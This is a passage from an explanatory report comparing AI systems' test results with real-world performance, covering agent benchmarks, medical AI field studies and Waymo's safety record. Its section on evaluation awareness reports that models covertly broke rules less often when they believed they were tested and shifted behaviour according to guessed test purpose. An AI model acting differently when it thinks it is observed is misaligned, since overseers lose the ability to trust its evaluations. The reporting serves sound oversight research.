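This calculation works for eight tasks drawn at random from the agent's usual work, but usually not for eight attempts at the same task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose one agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both score 90 per cent on a single run of the benchmark. Over eight attempts at each task, the first agent's pass^8 is 43 per cent and the second's is 90 per cent. In general, pass^*k* is the average of *p*ᵏ over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a given task. This average is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power *k*.

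Measured results fall between the two extremes. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested twelve models on 73 emergency-procedure tasks in a simulated cockpit, running each task three times. *GameLogicBench* (2026) gave coding agents three attempts to program the rules of computer games.

| Model | Benchmark | Success per attempt | All three, if independent | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.7-max | *AeroCopilotBench* | 58.9% | 20% | 50.7% |
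| gemini-3.5-flash | *AeroCopilotBench* | 59.4% | 21% | 42.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | *GameLogicBench* | 45.4% | 9% | 27.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | *GameLogicBench* | 34.7% | 4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | *GameLogicBench* | 34.7% | 4% | 15.3% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 have the same average, but the number of tasks solved on all three attempts was nearly 50% higher for GLM-5.2. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

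The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Running the first of the two imaginary agents three times and taking the majority result would raise its success rate from 90 to 97 per cent, but this would not help the second, which always fails on the same tasks. In the cockpit, many failures were of the first kind. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the procedure steps missed in one run were completed in another run of the same task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis, found the second kind. On one of its three types of task, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at any task, and the same failures recurred.

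Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for progress over time. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times each on 165 general office and research tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Where they could, they switched off the random choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors in the hardware. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

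Consistency was low for all the models, and larger ones were often no more consistent than smaller ones. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence matches its results, improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the others. Most models coped well when a tool failed or its data format changed, but many did worse when the experimenters merely reworded the instructions. The newest models broke customer service rules, for example by giving wrong refunds, much less often than earlier ones. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, so other set-ups might give different results.

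Some recent models appear to be more consistent. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test on scientific software, Gemini's result changed between attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, compared with eight for OpenAI's Astra. But across all the models, 28 per cent of model-task combinations included both a success and a failure within three attempts. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a useful assistant if a person checks its work. Without that check, each failure takes effect, so Rabanser and colleagues want more autonomous agents to meet a higher standard of reliability.

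### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort any of the comparisons so far. In 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported experiments in which models covertly broke rules less often when they believed they were being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

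Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, often detected that it was being tested. One set of tests gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, opportunities for blackmail and attempted murder. Anthropic withheld the full results, explaining that the model had often mentioned being tested and that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were all variations on three scenarios, so a model that recognised one could probably recognise the rest.

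Newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of awareness in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic counted a transcript only if the model's internal activity gave evidence that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. OpenAI also reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a document quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

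A developer cannot work out from a rate of 43 per cent how to correct the test results. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models only ever behaved better when they recognised a test, a developer could at least treat the failure rate in tests as a lower limit for the failure rate in use.

In an experiment at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all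 six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. In real use, a model that thinks nothing is at stake could do actual damage.

Hsu and Arnesen traced the gap to the models' guesses about the purpose of the test. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. Ignoring an unexpected warning would be sensible in a test of that kind. The two rates could differ because the cases differed, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model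 that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it.

The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. All six models came from the company that ran the study. Still, the experiment with stated purposes does not depend on the matching. It suggests that a simple correction for awareness of being tested is unlikely to work, because two models that recognise a test equally often could depart from their normal behaviour in opposite directions.

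The test was still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in use, although six models are too few to establish this firmly. OpenAI also warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because more capable models are better at spotting invented data or inconsistent tool replies. A developer who keeps the same test for years can't assume that a change in the score reflects a change in behaviour outside the test.

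### When several conditions change at once

In ordinary use, these differences occur together, and one can cancel or worsen another, so adding up the gaps from separate experiments does not give the combined result. The effect of adding a person also depends on who the person is. Someone supervising an agent may notice a failed attempt and run it again, which makes inconsistency less harmful. METR's maintainers could probably do this for code, since they found faults that the automated tests had missed. The people in the medical study could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones, so asking the model again might only have given them more to choose from.

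The experiments were also short, and mistakes in them had no real consequences. Nobody in the medical study was ill, the maintainers' decisions did not change software that people use, and the cockpit was a simulation. The medical participants worked through at most two scenarios, too few for them to learn when to distrust the model or to become careless about checking it. These habits form over months of use, and they can make a system safer or more dangerous even if the model stays the same.

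Developers can make their tests more like real use by building them from past failures. OpenAI did this after incidents with an agent that worked on long tasks inside the company. It argues that a test should match the mix and length of tasks in real use, and reports that improving a model's results on the new tests also made its behaviour safer in use. But the method needs a failure to start from, so it cannot warn of a new kind of failure before one has occurred.

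## Field studies in hospitals and clinics

Medicine has the best evidence on how the same AI system performs before and after release. Hospitals already record what happens to each patient, so researchers can check a developer's figures against later outcomes. The patients are also really ill, unlike the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment. Running a model on another hospital's patients shows whether its predictions are still accurate there. To find out whether the model helps patients, researchers also need a group of similar patients whose doctors don't use it.

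### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. In 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google Health had developed a deep learning system that was more than 90 per cent accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

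The evidence for this accuracy included a large test on Thai patients. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's grades on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme with those of an international panel of specialists, so the test population was close to the one the system would serve. But the test included only photographs clear enough to grade, and a clinic cannot count on every photograph being that clear.

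For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that had begun using the system. To avoid unreliable results, the system rejected any photograph below a quality threshold. According to MIT Technology Review, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse had seen no sign of disease. The software also ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection held up the whole queue.

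None of this affects accuracy as the earlier test measured it. If the system grades 80 of every 100 photographs and gets 95 per cent of those right, it gives a correct result for 76 of the 100, but its accuracy on gradable photographs is still 95 per cent.

Beede and colleagues found that the clinics' nurses, who had been making the first assessment themselves, varied in how well they could do it, a problem that an automatic grader could help with. The study had no comparison group and could not show whether the system improved patients' health. Its strength was finding obstacles, such as the lighting, that a test on stored photographs could not have revealed.

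A larger field study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate in detecting retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight, so its grading remained accurate outside the laboratory. As a safeguard, a specialist also checked every photograph. The clinics referred 31.5 per cent of the patients, including those with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, noted that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

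### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise in time. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

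Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from outside the data its developer used. Across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly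 one in five, and only 12 per cent of those involved sepsis.

Many of the missed patients were not harmed by the miss, because doctors recognised the illness themselves. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that 60 per cent of them received antibiotics in time. For the same reason, the number of cases the model caught overstates its benefit. Wong and colleagues found only 183 patients whom the model had flagged and doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

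The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure came largely from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

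The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a doctor learns nothing new from a prediction based on that order. A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital measured how the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). It fell to 0.62 when they excluded predictions made after a patient already met the criteria for sepsis.

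External validation at one hospital establishes little about how a model will perform at another. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the published studies of the Epic sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, although these hospitals have a particular need for a good alarm.

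### What the revised model changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The updated version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and outperformed the original at every site. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so an alarm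 could perform very differently in a hospital that copied another's setting. The updated version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of the sepsis cases had already met the criteria by then. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

Clinicians in all four systems could see the new version's alerts, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone has ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not risen since the switch, so this effect was probably small.

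Researchers can run a model silently, so that it calculates scores but nobody treating the patients sees them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts hospital group. The model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three widely used definitions of sepsis they applied.

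Even with the definition fixed, the result can depend on how predictions are counted. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 31,951 hospital stays in and around Boston. They first used the common method, which gives each patient one score. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. But doctors don't know in advance when sepsis will begin, so they can't pick out those eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether the current score correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

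Hospitals often limit alerts by muting them for some hours after the first, a strategy Wong and colleagues recommend. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which silenced the alerts that would have come closer to onset. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged each prediction over the next four hours. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model without local training, which may explain part of the difference.

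These studies measure prediction, but an accurate prediction helps only if someone acts on it in time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of TREWS, a different sepsis alarm, in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the patients but did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway.

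Comparing death rates before and after a hospital switches on an alarm has a similar weakness. Hospitals often introduce staff training and new treatment rules at the same time, and the mix of patients changes from year to year. If deaths fall, the alarm may have helped, but researchers cannot tell from this comparison how much of the fall it caused.

### Recalls and reports of injury

Many AI devices reach American hospitals without any clinical study. Most go through the 510(k) route, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device because it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route does not normally require clinical data (Healthcare Brew, 2025).

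*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter by Lee and colleagues in JAMA Health Forum (2025), examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the devices had been the subject of 182 recall events, and that about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by delay or loss of function. Devices with no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

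A recall means that someone found a fault serious enough to correct, not that the fault had injured anyone, and the remedy may be a software update. The absence of a recall is weak evidence of safety, because users have few chances to notice a fault in a little-used device. A clinical study might well have caught some of the errors before release, which would explain the link between missing validation and early recalls. But devices with and without such studies may also differ in their purpose, their makers and how widely hospitals use them. TechTarget reports that most of the recalls involved publicly traded companies. These companies may test their products less thoroughly before release, or they may just sell more products.

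Reports of injury are even harder to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Reuters, February 2026) describes the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use to find their way during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the software in 2021. Reports to the FDA of malfunctions and injuries rose from eight before the change to 100 after it, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, claiming that the AI contributed.

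The rise in reports is a reason to investigate, but the before-and-after comparison does not include the number of operations. If surgeons used the new version ten times as often, that would explain most of the increase. Publicity and lawsuits can also lead people to report events they would previously have ignored. The FDA collects these reports as warnings, accepts incomplete ones and does not intend them to establish cause. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

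To determine whether the new software caused injuries, investigators would need to know how many operations used each version. They would also need to reconstruct each injury to compare the instrument's actual position with the position the system showed. A higher injury rate with the new software would not be enough on its own, because surgeons might have started using the device for more difficult operations.

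### Randomised trials in Sweden and Kenya

A randomised trial randomly assigns patients or clinicians to groups with or without the AI system and observes both groups over the same period. Other changes, such as a new treatment rule, a bad winter or a change in reporting, then affect both groups about equally, so a difference larger than chance would explain is evidence that the system caused it.

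The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes how software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers, but it never cleared a woman by itself. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports earlier results showing 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected.

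The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, because detecting more cancers does not prove that screening has improved. Some detected cancers would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 53,043 women in the AI group with 52,872 in the control group. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

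The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the new method and 93 with the old, a difference that chance would often produce. Some headlines described this as a 12 per cent cut. The trial set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is no worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it did. Combined with the saving in work, this is a strong result for a health service short of radiologists.

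The Kenyan study tested a language model in ordinary primary care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, depending on whether it detects a possible error and how serious the error is. *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) notes that clinicians had to ask for advice in an earlier version. The later version runs automatically, so a busy clinician does not have to suspect a mistake to get help.

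*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without an AI support tool. Independent doctors then reviewed the visits for errors. OpenAI reports that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so for every 100 diagnostic errors without the tool, there were 84 with it.

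This evidence is weaker than MASAI's in several ways. OpenAI funded the study and its staff helped write the paper. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* notes that the paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in July 2025. The reviewers counted errors, which matter less to patients than recovery. The study randomised clinicians, so visits to the same clinician are not independent and the effective sample size is smaller than 39,849. Two patients died during the study, and iAfrica reports that reviewers thought both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. Leaving the decision to clinicians protects patients from the tool's mistakes but also lets clinicians ignore correct warnings.

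Both projects measured the clinicians and the software working together, which the early tests of the Thai and Epic systems had not done. They also chose tasks where trained people already did the work and could overrule the software. Penda fitted the tool to its clinicians' routine and encouraged them to use it, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* calls both steps necessary for the result. That is plausible given what happened in Thailand, but the trial randomised only access to the tool, not how the clinics introduced it, so it cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of those steps.

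Trials like these are slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, had to wait up to two years after each screening for interval cancers to appear, and published its final results in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that the trial tested version 1.7.0 of a commercial program called Transpara. The Penda study used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Regulators can approve a plan for some changes to a device in advance, but a hospital that buys a later version still has to judge how far the old trial applies to it. A silent run on the hospital's own patients would show within months whether the predictions are still good, but not how clinicians respond to them.

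## Driverless fleets: good averages and repeated failures

Driverless taxis are easier to study in use than hospital software. The cars record every mile and almost every collision, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest such record. Its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, and both kinds of failure continued after Waymo released a fix.

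### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two earlier accidents shaped how regulators view such failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Once a collision was imminent, the software waited another second before braking, a delay the engineers had added to prevent needless emergency stops.

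A safety driver sat behind the wheel to catch such errors, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and blamed Uber for making it likely. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the drivers, and it had no safety division or manager responsible for assessing risk. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for its lack of oversight.

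In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the edge of the road, as Cruise's engineers had designed it to do after a side impact. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

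The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out in meetings with regulators. They relied on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, although it found no proof that anyone had intended to deceive them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in the same month as the incident, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

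### Waymo's crash record

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to more than ten cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety page, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024) and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about three instead of 58). These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. The difference is greatest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. It is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169.

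To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers divide the number of cars in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. Kusano and colleagues published results from this method in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering the first 56.7 million miles. Their peer-reviewed figures, as Waymo summarises them, were close to the current ones, with 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (2025) reports an 85 per cent reduction for suspected serious injuries.

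Several of the choices behind the human rate are open to dispute. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That figure is a national estimate and may not fit each city. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is correct because the total mileage includes both drivers' miles. Counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

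It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare the fleet with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and old cars with few safety features. A sober, alert driver in a new car would be a stricter standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims to compare Waymo's cars with drivers in general and with drivers of newer cars. In 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but nobody has yet made the same comparison with sober drivers.

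The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined the crash reports that driverless car companies filed between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

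Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Crash counts can mislead without mileage. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while the number per million miles fell.

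The evidence about deaths is much thinner. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's record would fall just short of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to show that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers. A single death raises the 95 per cent upper bound from 1.1 to about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. Waymo cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the other cars. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the statistics include crashes regardless of fault.

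Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths and does not publish one. Serious injuries and deaths often have the same causes, so it would be surprising if cars with so few serious injuries caused more deaths than human drivers, but this is an inference from injuries. The total also combines many versions of the software, and a new version may not behave like the old ones.

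### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) recounts that in September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The car passed close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. In its opening document, NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

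Waymo found a cause that month. Its cars are designed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. As with the Mars Polar Lander, two functions that worked as designed had interacted badly.

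Waymo's account is in the recall notice it filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Such a recall does not take cars off the road, because Waymo owns them all and can change their software remotely. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", the company sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected cars. It filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

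Austin's school district already doubted that the fix had worked. It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, although the update did not reach every car until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed the update was sufficient. In a statement to KSAT, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed the cars were now "better than human drivers" around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports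 of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025).

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

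The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had not driven on to make way for the bus. It had stopped correctly and referred a doubtful case to a remote worker, which is a standard safeguard, but the worker gave the wrong answer. That is a different fault from the one in the recall, but it produces the same hazard. Human drivers often break this law too, as the other five vehicles did. The NTSB is still working on the probable cause.

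In a separate incident on 23 January, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the summary with which NHTSA (2026) opened its inquiry, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. That account involved no school bus, and a careful human driver might also have hit the child.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

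Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the police act on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Monthly counts of how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and how many times they passed it would be more useful. Waymo presumably has these figures, since it would need them to support its claim to do better than human drivers.

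### The closed freeway lanes

In November 2025, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had improved how it handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that his car had sped up among the construction signs while police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

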